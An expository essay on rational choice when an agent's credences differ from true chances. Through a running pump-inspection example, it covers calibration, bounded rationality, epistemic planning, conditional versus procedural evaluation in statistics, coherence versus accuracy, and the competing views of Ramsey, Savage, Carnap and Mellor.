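# Rational decision procedures when an agent's credences differ from the true chances

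## Credence, chance and expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. On this account, an agent should weight the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. In most real decisions, the only probabilities she has are her own, and they may be wrong. It is then unclear whether following the theory is still rational, and how much value she loses because of the error.

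An engineer has to decide whether to inspect a pump. An inspection costs 10 and catches any fault, so an inspected pump will not fail. If she skips the inspection, she loses 100 if the pump fails and nothing if it keeps running. Her credence that it will fail without an inspection is 0.05, so she calculates that skipping has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, against 10 for inspecting, and she skips. But suppose the chance of failure is in fact 0.2. Skipping then has an expected loss of 20, and inspecting is the better act. Her arithmetic is sound and her aims are sensible, and the two verdicts differ only because her credence differs from the chance.

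### The terms, read off the example

The engineer's 0.05 is a credence, a degree of belief in a proposition expressed as a number from 0 to 1. On the usual reading it corresponds to the odds at which she would bet, here 19 to 1 against failure. The pump's 0.2 is a chance, the objective probability of an event, whatever anyone believes about it. Expected utility theory comes in a version for each, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains: one version ranks lotteries whose objective probabilities are part of their description, the other ranks acts by the agent's own probabilities for the states of the world. The sum has the same form in both:

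$$EU(a) = \sum_i p(E_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Here the $E_i$ are the events that might occur, and $u(x_i)$ is the utility of the outcome of act $a$ if $E_i$ occurs. Counting losses as negative utilities, skipping the inspection has an expected utility of 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 0 = −5 using the engineer's credence and −20 using the true chance. Inspecting has an expected utility of −10 in both cases.

The nature of chance is disputed. Most philosophers accept some form of the Principal Principle, which holds that someone who knows the chance of an event and nothing else relevant should adopt that chance as her credence. The principle gives no method for finding the chance. Frequencies are good evidence for chances but are not the same thing, since two slightly different chances can easily produce the same run of outcomes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Some Basic Principles About Chance*). The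 statistician Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, denies that single cases have objective risks at all, and Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that even the probabilities of dice and roulette wheels depend on somebody's model of them. The 0.2 in the pump example is stipulated. A reader who shares these doubts can take it as the frequency of failure among pumps in the same condition, and the engineer still faces the same problem.

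Inspecting has the higher expected utility when 100 × p exceeds 10, so when the probability of failure is above 0.1. This is the decision threshold, the probability at which the two acts have equal expected utility. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give the general formula for choices between two acts, which is the loss from a needless precaution divided by the sum of that loss and what a needed precaution saves. A needless inspection loses 10 and a needed one saves 90, so the threshold is 10/(10 + 90) = 0.1. The threshold depends only on the stakes. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe an umbrella decision with the same threshold, where carrying the umbrella on a dry day loses 0.1 and going without it on a wet day loses 0.9. In a similar example of Höltgen's, the losses are 1 and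 3, so the umbrella is worth taking only when the probability of rain is above 0.25.

The engineer treated her credence as the chance when she compared it with the threshold. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, calls this the plug-in policy. Her regret is the expected utility, computed with the chance, that she gives up by not taking the best available act, which is 20 − 10 = 10. Regret in this sense does not depend on the outcome, so it is still 10 even if the pump runs for years and she has saved the price of an inspection.

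### Ignorance, miscalibration and misspecification

Whether a credence of 0.05 is a mistake when the chance is 0.2 depends on the engineer's other credences and on what happens to the other pumps.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Gopalan and Hu define it for a predictor $p$ that assigns a probability to each case $x$, with $y$ equal to 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it gives out,

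$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v\,] = v$$

If an engineer is calibrated, one in five of the pumps to which she gives a 0.2 credence of failure will fail. She can be calibrated without knowing any individual pump's chance of failure. Suppose her store holds equal numbers of two types of pump, one with a 0.02 chance of failure and the other with a 0.38 chance, and she can't tell them apart. Since she knows the mix, her credence that any given pump will fail is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.2. One in five pumps does fail, so she is perfectly calibrated, even though her credence differs from every pump's true chance of failure by 0.18.

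Under the plug-in policy she inspects them all. This is right for the bad pumps, but skipping a good one would have had an expected loss of only 2, so inspecting it has a regret of 8. She cannot do better with what she knows, because inspecting every pump costs 10 apiece, skipping every pump loses 20 apiece on average, and tossing a coin each time falls in between. Simeone proves more generally that if an agent's probabilities are calibrated, the plug-in policy does at least as well on average as any other policy that uses only those probabilities, though it can do worse in a particular case. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), a paper on how to measure calibration, shows that a calibrated agent's average loss is exactly the loss she would have predicted from her own probabilities.

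Calibration doesn't show how much a forecaster knows. Dawid gives the example of a place where it rains on half the days. A forecaster who says 50% every evening is calibrated, and so is one with a crystal ball who says 0 or 100% and is always right. Dawid also shows how forecasts made with more and with less information are related. If both are properly calibrated to the information behind them, the better-informed probabilities vary but average out to the less-informed one, as 0.02 and 0.38 average to 0.2. More detailed information, such as whether a pump has hairline cracks, might spread them further, perhaps all the way to 0 and 1. This is one reason he doubts that any of these numbers is *the* risk of a given pump.

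The engineer with a credence of 0.05 might be well calibrated but unable to tell which pumps are worse. If one pump in six fails with chance 0.2 and the other five with chance 0.02, the average chance is 0.05, so a credence of 0.05 for each pump matches the failure rate across the whole store. Her pump is one of the worse ones, so skipping it has a regret of 10, but skipping is still the best policy for the pumps she cannot tell apart from it.

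An agent is miscalibrated when her stated probabilities don't match the actual frequencies. Suppose she gives each of a group of pumps a 0.05 probability of failing, but one in five fails. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe such errors with a calibration curve, a function from each stated probability to the actual frequency; hers takes 0.05 to 0.2. Someone who knew the curve could correct her without knowing anything more about pumps, by replacing each 0.05 with 0.2. This correction wouldn't help if her credences were already calibrated but she couldn't tell one pump from another.

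The same credence can suffer from both, and the arithmetic keeps them apart. Return to the store with two types in equal numbers, and let the engineer give every pump 0.05. Score each credence by the square of its distance from the outcome. Her average score is 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.1825, which splits, following a decomposition that Perez-Lebel and colleagues use, into three parts:

| Part of the error | Calculation | Size |
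|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | (0.05 − 0.2)² | 0.0225 |
| Unlike pumps under one number | 0.18², the variance of the chances around 0.2 | 0.0324 |
| Randomness | average of chance × (1 − chance) | 0.1276 |

An engineer who knew every pump's chance of failure would still score 0.1276, because the outcomes are random. The actual engineer can calculate her miscalibration, 0.0225, and the remaining 0.16 from a record of failures alone. She cannot tell how much of the 0.16 comes from her ignorance and how much from the pumps' randomness until she finds some feature to sort the pumps by. Gopalan and Hu likewise note that a predictor's large squared error may mean that nature is random or that it follows a pattern too complicated for the predictor.

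An agent's model is misspecified when none of the hypotheses she considers is true. Suppose the engineer thinks that each pump of this make has a 0.02 chance of failing or that each has a 0.08 chance, and she finds the two hypotheses equally likely. Her credence that a given pump will fail is the average, 0.05, but the true chance is 0.2. However many failures she sees, her credence remains a weighted average of 0.02 and 0.08, so it never exceeds 0.08 or reaches the threshold. Simeone warns in general terms that the choice of a family of models biases any decision-maker who relies on it, and that the agent's estimate of her own performance is dependable only if the model is valid.

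A misspecified model usually produces miscalibrated credences, but not always. A second engineer, working in the store with two equally common types of pump, might consider only hypotheses on which all pumps have the same chance of failure. All these hypotheses are false, but after a long record of failures her credence that a pump will fail settles close to 0.2. She is then about as well calibrated as a colleague who knows that there are two types. The two engineers will differ when the supplier sends a batch of only one type, because only her colleague has a hypothesis that allows for such a batch.

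### What one outcome can show

What happens to the pump that the engineer skipped cannot show whether her credence was wrong. If the pump fails, that is compatible with her credence, because she never ruled failure out. If it keeps running, that is still compatible with a 0.2 chance of failure, which left a 0.8 chance that it would run.

The outcome gives some evidence about the chance of failure. A failure is four times as probable if the chance is 0.2 as it is if the chance is 0.05, so it counts against her credence of 0.05. A pump that keeps running is about 1.2 times as probable at 0.05 as at 0.2 (0.95 against 0.8), so it counts slightly in her favour. If the chance is in fact 0.2, the pump still keeps running four times out of five, so her error will most likely produce slight evidence that her credence was correct. A single outcome can refute a credence only if that credence is 0 or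 1.

Calibration also cannot be a property of one credence about one pump. Höltgen defines any finite set of predictions as calibrated if their sum equals the number of events that occur. Credences of 0.05 in the failure of each of twenty pumps are therefore calibrated if exactly one pump fails. A credence about a single pump is calibrated only if it equals the outcome, 0 or 1, so neither 0.05 nor the true chance, 0.2, can be calibrated whatever happens.

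With many pumps, the engineer can check her credences against the number of failures. If she gives a credence of 0.05 to the failure of each of a hundred pumps, and they fail independently, she expects about 5 failures, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If the chance is 0.2, she will see about 20, far too many to put down to bad luck. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) states the general rule that we cannot measure an individual probability from data but can measure an average over a large enough class of cases, and that a model whose implied average does not match must be wrong somewhere. The data still do not determine the exact chance, since twenty failures in a hundred fit 0.19 or 0.21 nearly as well as 0.2.

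Whether credences are calibrated also depends on which cases go into the class. If it rains on alternate days, Dawid's forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated over the whole year but not over the odd-numbered days, when it rains every time or never. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for the few patients with a particular history. If the engineer who gives 0.2 to every pump in the mixed store learns that serial numbers reveal the type, credences that were calibrated over the whole store will turn out to be badly wrong in each half.

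Because a single prediction cannot be validated, Höltgen proposes that people justify and evaluate policies rather than single actions. He concedes that this is harder to apply to a few grave decisions, such as choices of treatment for breast cancer, because we can't expect calibration over so small a set. The engineer also faces a single decision, whether to inspect one pump. We can ask whether it is rational for her to decide by the plug-in policy when her credences may differ from the chances, and also whether it is rational for her to skip this pump, whose chance of failing is 0.2.

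## Judging a procedure and judging what it concludes

It may be rational for the engineer to use the plug-in policy but irrational for her to skip this pump. Such pairs of judgments are a persistent difficulty for the theory of bounded rationality, which studies how agents with limited time, attention and computing power should reason. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, calls this the problem of rational irrationality, in which a way of deciding that seems rational sometimes leads to an act that seems irrational.

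His example is a traveller who books a hotel room by satisficing, which means looking at the options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough. She wants a room that costs less than $150, lies within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She turns down an excellent $100 room with a first-rate rewards programme because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely satisfactory room at the top of her price range. As a satisficer, she ignores how far a room beats her limits and any advantages she didn't list, and she doesn't let strengths make up for weaknesses. Satisficing can still be sensible here, because comparing every room on every feature takes time, people often can't calculate expected utility in full, and in some settings simple rules reliably beat elaborate ones. Yet she had more reason to take the $100 room, and she would probably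 change her booking if a friend pointed this out.

The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921. He wrote that when deliberation isn't worth the effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad expects most philosophers to find this too close to a contradiction.

The same thing can happen with pumps. In the earlier example of the store, one pump in six has a 0.2 chance of failing and the rest have a 0.02 chance, so skipping every inspection loses 5 per pump on average. Suppose maintenance logs show which pumps are bad, but reading each log takes time worth 3. If the engineer reads every log, inspects the bad pumps and skips the good ones, she loses (1/6) × 10 + (5/6) × 2 = 3.33 per pump on average. Reading the logs adds 3, for a total of 6.33, so she does better to skip every pump without reading them. She will eventually skip a bad pump that its log would have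 identified, with an expected loss of 20 instead of the 10 for an inspection.

### Three answers

Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality, wrote that "Behavior is procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation." On this view, which Thorstad calls the way of indirection, an act is as rational as the procedure that produced it. If it was rational to satisfice, it was rational to book whatever room resulted, and the paradox disappears because the act was never irrational. Most theorists of bounded rationality have followed Simon.

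Thorstad tests the view on a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, because they read "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00". The right answer is 5 cents, so their reasoning has clearly gone wrong. But they may still be supervising their thinking well. Checking every quick answer by explicit calculation would waste a great deal of effort and checking none would lead to many mistakes, so a sensible reasoner checks some and accepts a few errors. Experiments suggest that people do monitor themselves on this puzzle, since they take longer over it and feel less sure of their answer than they do with versions that lack the tempting mistake. Thorstad wants to say that they supervised their thinking rationally but reasoned badly and ended with an irrational belief. A defender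 of indirection has to say that the good supervision makes the reasoning and the belief rational too.

She could reply that whether an act or belief is rational depends on whether the reasoning that immediately produced it was rational, and on nothing further back. The answer of 10 cents would then be irrational because the quick substitution was. But she would have to explain why the rationality of a belief depends on the reasoning behind it when the rationality of that reasoning doesn't depend on the supervision behind it.

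Another way out is to lower the standard for acts. Michael Slote argued that an act is right if it is good enough, even when a better one is available. On this view, the traveller acted rationally as well as deliberating rationally, because the hotel room was satisfactory. Thorstad calls this the way of weakening. One of Slote's own examples is a hard case for it. A woman sells her house at a price she considers satisfactory, although she could get more with no added delay or risk, and her only reason is that the lower price is good enough. Thorstad suspects that anyone who finds this reasonable is tacitly imagining some drawback to asking for more, such as a slower sale. Without one, she is refusing free money, which she could at least give to charity. He adds that people who learn that they have booked the wrong room or borrowed too much usually want to undo it. They may defend how they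 decided, but they don't claim that the result was good enough to keep.

Thorstad's own answer is level separation. He keeps the maximizing standard and applies it directly to both acts and ways of deciding. Booking a room is rational if no other booking has higher expected utility, and satisficing is rational if no other way of deciding does. The two verdicts can differ because the time and effort spent deliberating count against a way of deciding but not against a room. In the pump store, leaving the logs closed is rational because 5 is less than 6.33, and skipping the bad pump is irrational because 20 is more than 10. On this account, Knight was wrong to say that it can be rational to act irrationally, but he was close to the truth that rational deliberation can end in an irrational act. Thorstad also thinks that theorists should give at least as much weight to assessing procedures as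 to assessing acts, since the limits on human thinking matter most in assessing procedures.

Thorstad applies this distinction to a mother who is short of money and focuses on the week's food, the children's schooling and the electricity bill. With little attention left for long-term debt, she borrows more than she can repay, and her family loses its home. Thorstad judges that she allocated her attention rationally but that taking the loan was irrational. To support the second judgment, he argues that her family can blame her for the loan, and that she would not be blameworthy if she had acted rationally. This is the weakest step in his case, because a critic may say that if she gave the loan as much thought as she could, her family has suffered a misfortune and has nothing to blame her for. The distinction is useful even to someone who doesn't blame her. Suppose a political theorist holds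 that people have no claim to help when they lose their homes through their own irrational choices. On this view, the mother has no claim if the irrational choice can be an act, such as taking the loan, but she has one if it must be a choice about how to think.

Level separation doesn't yet settle the case of the engineer who gives her pump a credence of 0.05. The hotel guest and the engineer with the closed logs didn't use information within their reach. The engineer with the credence of 0.05 may have used everything she had, and by her own probabilities skipping has the higher expected utility. Her procedure and her act are both rational if the standard for acts uses her credences, but her act is not if the standard uses the chances. Thorstad's standard for acts is expected utility, and he doesn't say which probabilities it uses.

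### A regress of procedures

If procedures need assessing, so do the ways of choosing them. Thorstad gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Her basic problem is which sum to save. She can also choose how to think about the sum, which gives a larger problem with procedures among the options, and she can choose how to select a procedure, which gives a still larger one. Each enlargement has the same justification as the one before, so there seems to be no point at which to stop, and it is unclear which of these problems she faces.

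Some theorists have looked for a limit to the series, a problem large enough to include every deliberation an agent could undertake, and have called rational whatever the best option in that problem entails. Thorstad objects that such problems look nothing like the ones people face. They may also lack acceptable solutions. In one of these models, a solution exists only if the agent's procedure returns the same act whatever the state of the world, so that she ignores all evidence. Jon Elster proposed that at some level the agent should stop deliberating and take a satisfactory option. Thorstad replies that a satisficer still has to set her limits, order her search and decide when to accept less, and that she can deliberate about each of these.

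Under level separation, the series does no harm. An agent faces problems about what to do, how to decide and perhaps how to supervise her deciding, and each can have its own best answer without a joint solution to them all. Thorstad thinks people face only the first few problems in the series, because they cannot act on considerations of any higher order. They don't have to solve even these by calculation, since a feeling that an answer is wrong may be enough to make them check it. Thorstad can allow this because he uses expected utility to assess choices and doesn't require the agent to compute it. The engineer's decision to leave the logs closed can be correct even if she never worked out that 5 is less than 6.33.

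### Methods, plans and dispositions

Kagan (2018), in *The paradox of methods*, describes a similar conflict in ethics. Many moral principles are difficult or impossible to apply correctly in every situation. Their defenders therefore offer a method for deciding with limited knowledge, and say that the right act, given those limits, is the one the method picks. When the method picks an act that the principle rules out, that act is both right and not right. The engineer faces this conflict if her principle is to take the act that is best given the true chances and her method is the plug-in policy. Kagan surveys attempts to remove the contradiction and finds none completely satisfactory. Level separation formally removes it by calling the method rational and the act irrational. But the engineer has one decision to make, and knowing that the two verdicts concern different things doesn't help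 her make it.

The same split appears in the theory of belief. Schoenfield (2015), in *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy*, asks which epistemic plan is rational, where an epistemic plan assigns credences to each body of evidence an agent might receive. She imagines a perfectly rational agent who has no evidence yet and who is choosing a plan for a robot. If *A* measures the accuracy of credences and *P*(*s*) stands for the credences that plan *P* recommends on the evidence available in state *s*, the agent can rank plans by their expected accuracy:

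$$EA(P) = \sum_s \Pr(s)\,A(P(s), s)$$

The plan with the highest value is the best plan to follow. The formula assumes that the robot will do what the plan recommends. People often fail to do what they plan, so Schoenfield also defines the best plan to make, which maximizes the expected accuracy of the credences an agent would end up with as a result of making it. For example, someone who always runs half an hour late should plan to leave at 10 if she wants to leave at 10:30. Similarly, a local who gives a confused stranger directions to the station should describe the long, simple route, because the stranger would get lost on the short one.

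The difference matters most to agents with evidence that their own reasoning is unreliable, such as a pilot whose altitude may be impairing his judgment. Suppose the engineer can read the logs at no cost but is so tired that half the time she mistakes good pumps for bad and bad for good. Sorting the pumps correctly would lose her 3.33 per pump, and sorting them the wrong way round would lose (5/6) × 10 + (1/6) × 20 = 11.67, so if she plans to sort them, her expected loss is 7.5. If she plans to skip them all, she will succeed and lose 5. Sorting the pumps is therefore the best plan to follow, but skipping them is the best plan to make. Schoenfield suggests that "rational" may be ambiguous between the two, and that someone planning her own conduct should care about which plan is best to make.

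Topey replies in *Best Laid Plans* that the two standards recommend different rules only if the theorist idealizes the agent to different degrees when applying them. Theorists who rank plans by how well they would do if followed consider only plans the agent is able to follow, since otherwise "believe exactly what is true" would always win. Which plans she can follow depends on how far they idealize her. If she is never tired, she can sort the pumps correctly, and planning to do so has the same result as doing so. If she is tired, she cannot sort them correctly, and skipping them all is both the best plan she can follow and the best plan to make.

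His proof extends this to plans that the agent expects to bungle. Suppose she makes such a plan, and let *r*″ be what she expects to do as a result. This may be a mixture, such as correct sorting half the time and reversed sorting the other half. Making the plan is worth exactly as much as following *r*″. She can bring about *r*″ by trying and failing to carry out the plan, so it was already among the available rules and cannot beat the best of them. In the store example, trying to sort amounts to following a rule that loses 7.5, while skipping loses 5.

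The argument depends mainly on the premise that *r*″ is available. The person who always runs late leaves at 10:30 only if she aims for 10, and if she aims for 10:30 she leaves at 11. Topey has to count her aiming for 10 as a way of committing to leave at 10:30. This is plausible enough, but it means that a plan to follow no longer has to be one the agent thinks of as her plan. If he is right, Schoenfield and her opponents disagree only about how idealized a notion of rationality they want, which is an older question. Topey prefers to idealize the agent's reasoning but not her knowledge of how well she reasons. A perfect reasoner might then receive misleading evidence that she is impaired.

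The rule at stake in this debate is conditionalization. An agent conditionalizes if, on learning *E*, she sets her new credence in any hypothesis *H* to her earlier credence in *H* given *E*:

$$\Pr\nolimits_E(H) = \Pr(H \mid E)$$

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that an ideal agent who has not yet received her evidence will expect conditionalizing to be the plan that gives her the most accurate credences. Topey points out that to conclude she must conditionalize when the evidence comes in, they also need the premise that she is required to carry out the plans she was required to make. They need it because the credences by which she judged the plan are out of date once she has the evidence.

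Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that conditionalization is a bad plan even for an agent who is sure to carry it out. People judge a plan in advance, from their own point of view, by how things will go if they execute it. A planner should therefore consider that by then she will have learned *E*, which is a different fact from *E* itself, and will have adopted the new credence. Horowitz imagines that she is choosing a pet for her son and may buy either a red salamander or a spotted one. She wants you to be right, so she will buy whichever one you believe the pet is, and if you are undecided she will toss a coin. You learn that the pet is a salamander. Conditionalizing gives you a credence of 0.5 in red, which seems reasonable. But the plan to become certain that it is red would make you perfectly accurate, because your certainty would lead her to buy the red one.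 If people judge plans by the accuracy they yield when executed, they must prefer a plan that looks irrational. Conditionalization also fails Schoenfield's standard, since Schoenfield's own argument implies that the best plan to make departs from it.

Horowitz responds by defending conditionalization as a disposition. Theorists usually judge dispositions from outside, and they can ask whether a person's changes of belief fit what she has learned. Connie and Donnie are both confident that if the pet is a lizard, it is green. When they learn that it is a lizard, Connie becomes confident that it is green and Donnie becomes confident that it is blue. Connie does better because her new belief is accurate as judged by her old ones. A third character, Super-Connie, also uses facts about how her own learning and believing will turn out, so she will be more accurate than Connie. Horowitz denies that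 this makes her more rational, since rationality requires only responding to what one has learned, not omniscience.

Her argument depends on the judgment that 0.5 is the rational credence in the salamander case, and a philosopher who cares only about accuracy could accept certainty instead. She also leaves the standard for good dispositions largely undeveloped. But if she is right, a disposition can be rational even when the agent can identify in advance another that would serve her better. The engineer's habit of acting on her credences would not be irrational merely because she can foresee that it will sometimes work out badly.

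### Two instruments and a coin

Statisticians have their own form of the dispute, about how to state the error of a measurement. David Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, imagined an experimenter who tosses a coin to decide between a precise and an imprecise instrument, and who knows which one she has used. Let the engineer measure the wear on a pump in this way, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1 on the precise gauge and 10 on the imprecise one. Over many tosses her mean squared error is

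$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10^2) = 50.5$$

and the square root of this is about 7.1. The figure is correct for the whole procedure, coin included, but it doesn't fit either gauge. It exaggerates the error of the precise gauge sevenfold and understates that of the imprecise one.

Using the wrong figure can change what she does. Suppose a pump fails if its wear exceeds a certain limit, she had no prior opinion about the wear, and the coin gave her the imprecise gauge. The gauge shows wear 12 units below the limit. Using that gauge's own error, she calculates a 0.115 probability that the true wear is over the limit. This is above the threshold of 0.1, so she should inspect. If she instead uses the average error of 7.1, she gets 0.046 and skips the inspection.

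A statistician can make this mistake by looking for the procedure that performs best on average. Suppose the engineer must report each measurement with a margin of error that covers the true value 95% of the time. She can require 95% coverage for each gauge separately, or only for the procedure as a whole.

| Requirement | Precise gauge | Imprecise gauge | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% coverage on each gauge | ±1.96 | ±19.6 | ±10.8 |
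| 95% coverage on average, with the smallest average margin | ±2.7 (covers 99.4%) | ±16.8 (covers 90.6%) | ±9.7 |

The procedure in the lower row is better by the standard used to select it, because it has the same average coverage with smaller average margins. It makes up for lower coverage on the imprecise gauge with higher coverage on the precise one, where extra coverage widens the margins less. But an engineer who holds the imprecise gauge and reports 95% knows that margins like hers cover the truth only 90.6% of the time. Cox made the same point about significance tests. The test with the greatest overall power can use a lax significance level for the imprecise instrument and a very strict one for the precise instrument. He concluded that the experimenter should reason from the instrument she used. The result of the toss provides no information about the quantity she is measuring, but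 it determines how precise her measurement is.

Abraham Wald, in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), had built a general theory on the evaluation of whole procedures. A procedure δ maps each possible set of data *X* to an act. Its risk, when the true state of the world is θ, is its average loss over all the data that might have come up:

$$R(\theta, \delta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[L(\theta, \delta(X))\right]$$

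A statistician following Wald rejects a procedure if another has no higher risk in any state and a lower risk in at least one. Among the remaining procedures, she might choose the one with the smallest maximum risk. She compares procedures without using the data she actually obtains. Someone who evaluates conditionally instead chooses the act with the lowest expected loss given the observed data *x*.

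The two approaches recommend the same acts to an agent who has prior probabilities for the states. Her average risk over the states equals the average, over the data *x* she might see, of her expected loss given *x*. Taking the best act for each *x* therefore gives her the procedure with the lowest average risk. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every procedure worth considering either has the lowest average risk for some prior or is a limit of procedures that do. The approaches conflict when a statistician has no prior and relies on a guarantee such as 95% average coverage, or when she quotes the procedure's average as a description of one result.

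An agent should judge a particular case by the average only if she knows nothing relevant that distinguishes it from the others. The engineer with the imprecise gauge has such information and should use it. The engineer who cannot tell her pump from the others has only the failure rate of the whole store to rely on.

### Coherence as a test of procedures

Theorists often judge a way of thinking by whether its results are coherent, meaning that an agent's credences obey the probability axioms, her beliefs are consistent and her preferences are transitive. This test has the advantage that one can apply it without knowing the chances. Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that agents with limited powers often have to give up some coherence to get more accurate judgments or better decisions.

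Take a buyer who wants an automatic car and considers price before safety. If she always takes the cheapest automatic and looks at safety only to break exact ties, her choices are perfectly transitive, but she will buy a much more dangerous car to save a few dollars. She does better to ignore price differences under $1,000 and let safety decide in those cases. Thorstad gives her three cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
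|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety (stars) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

She chooses A over B because their prices are close and A is safer. She chooses B over C for the same reason. But she chooses C over A because C is $1,200 cheaper. The improved rule has therefore given her intransitive preferences, which the crude rule could never do.

Thorstad finds the same pattern in people who use several methods. Someone who chooses a breakfast cereal carefully once and then buys it by habit will keep buying it for a while as the boxes shrink and the price rises. One week she reconsiders and switches, which conflicts with her choice the week before because nothing has changed since then. A shopper who used one crude rule every week would never contradict herself but would keep buying the worse cereal.

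This seems to clash with results in the theory of credences, which tie accuracy closely to coherence. Suppose the engineer has a credence of 0.05 that a pump will fail and 0.85 that it will not. These should add up to 1, and the nearest pair that does is 0.10 and 0.90. If the pump fails, the sum of her squared errors is 1.625 with the original pair and 1.62 with the coherent one. If it doesn't fail, the sums are 0.025 and 0.02. The coherent pair is more accurate either way, and under fairly general assumptions, moving any incoherent set of credences towards the nearest coherent one makes it more accurate whatever happens. Thorstad accepts the theorem but points out that it compares finished sets of credences and leaves out how the agent arrived at them. To be more coherent, she would have to think differently, for instance by using fewer methods or less information, and she can lose more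 accuracy that way than she gains from the added coherence.

His case rests on constructed examples and on the general finding that no simple rule does well everywhere. He shows how the tradeoff can arise and claims that it is common, but he doesn't measure how large it is. Even so, coherence is a poor test for choosing between procedures. An engineer who gives failure 0.05 and survival 0.95 is coherent, but she makes the wrong choice when the chance of failure is 0.2. A colleague who uses separate rules of thumb and gives failure 0.18 and survival 0.80 is incoherent, but she correctly inspects the pump whichever number she uses.

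According to Thorstad, philosophers who think that agents should be as coherent as their limits allow can respond in several ways. They can treat coherence as a special requirement on how attitudes fit together, and concede that agents often ought, all things considered, to be less coherent than they could be. They can insist that coherence comes first, but then they must explain why anyone should care about being rational in that sense when she could have more accurate beliefs and make better decisions. Or they can weigh coherence against accuracy and the quality of decisions, but then they must say how much of one to trade for the other, and Thorstad finds it hard to see how they would decide this.

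## Which probabilities a rational choice must answer to

Thorstad assesses acts by expected utility but leaves open which probabilities go into it, and the verdict on the engineer depends on that. Her evidence may support her credence of 0.05, the chance of 0.2 or a different number. Bishop Joseph Butler wrote in 1736 that probability is the very guide of life. Richard Bradley, in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, notes that the slogan could refer to a person's own degrees of belief, to the support her evidence gives, or to objective chance. The three readings give different verdicts on engineers who all have a credence of 0.05 and all skip the inspection:

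| Engineer | Failures in her records | Chance | Judged by her credence | Judged by her evidence | Judged by the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted misleading records | 5 in 100 | 0.2 | Rational | Rational | Not rational |
| Ignored good records | 20 in 100 | 0.2 | Rational | Not rational | Not rational |
| Ignored misleading records | 20 in 100 | 0.05 | Rational | Not rational | Rational |

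### Her own credences

The least demanding standard comes from Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. Ramsey held that desires and opinions determine what people do, a view quoted in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017). In *Truth and Probability* (1926), he measured a person's degrees of belief by the bets she would accept, and showed that these degrees must obey the laws of probability if her choices are consistent.

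An engineer whose credences are 0.05 that a pump will fail and 0.85 that it won't would accept bets that guarantee her a loss. She would accept 5 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the pump fails, and 85 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Someone who buys both pays her 90 cents and collects a dollar whatever happens. If her credences were 0.05 and 0.95 and the true chance of failure were 0.2, she would lose an average of 15 cents on each failure ticket she sold, but no set of bets at her prices would guarantee her a loss.

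Savage reached a similar result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) from conditions on preferences alone. One condition is that if an agent prefers one act to another supposing an event happens, and also supposing it doesn't, she prefers it outright. He proved that anyone who meets all his conditions ranks acts by expected utility, using one particular set of probabilities. These probabilities come from her own preferences, and none of the conditions requires them to match anything outside her. The engineer who skips therefore chooses as Savage's theory requires. This standard also has the advantage that she can always apply it, because she can consult her own credences even if she knows nothing about the chances.

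Ramsey himself thought that beliefs should be more than consistent. Later in the same essay, he considers a man who, whenever he sees a yellow toadstool, concludes that it is unwholesome. Ramsey says the best degree of belief for this habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. By this test, the engineer has a bad habit if he assigns a 0.05 probability of failure to pumps that fail one time in five, even if his bets are consistent.

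### Her evidence

Rudolf Carnap took the second view in *Probability as a Guide in Life* (1947). He held that the degree to which evidence confirms a claim measures how far one should rely on the claim when acting. Similarly, *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* defines the evidential probability of a proposition, relative to some information, as the degree of belief that the information warrants. An engineer who has seen 20 pumps in 100 fail but gives the next one a 0.05 probability of failing because it looks sturdy has made a mistake that her bets alone wouldn't reveal. Under this standard, people are also not at fault for missing facts they had no way of finding out. If the engineer's records show 5 failures in 100, she can rationally skip the inspection even though the true chance of failure is 0.2.

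It is hard to say how much belief a body of evidence warrants. Suppose the engineer has watched six pumps of this make and none has failed. If she starts by treating all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, her probability that the next pump will fail is (0 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.125, so she should inspect. Another standard starting point, due to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives (0 + ½)/(6 + 1) = 0.071, so she should skip the inspection. Both starting points are meant for people with no prior information. The difference would hardly matter with a hundred pumps on record, but with only six, anyone who calls her choice irrational has to defend a starting point as well as cite the evidence.

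### The chances

Hugh Mellor argued for the third standard. In *The Matter of Chance* (1971), he defined chances by the degrees of belief that someone who knew them would have. He later concluded that a theory built on credences at best describes how people decide, and that a theory of how they should decide would have to use chances. He made this argument in *Objective Decision Making* (1983) and in *What Does Subjective Decision Theory Tell Us?*, an essay in *Ramsey's Legacy* (2005), edited by Lillehammer and Mellor.

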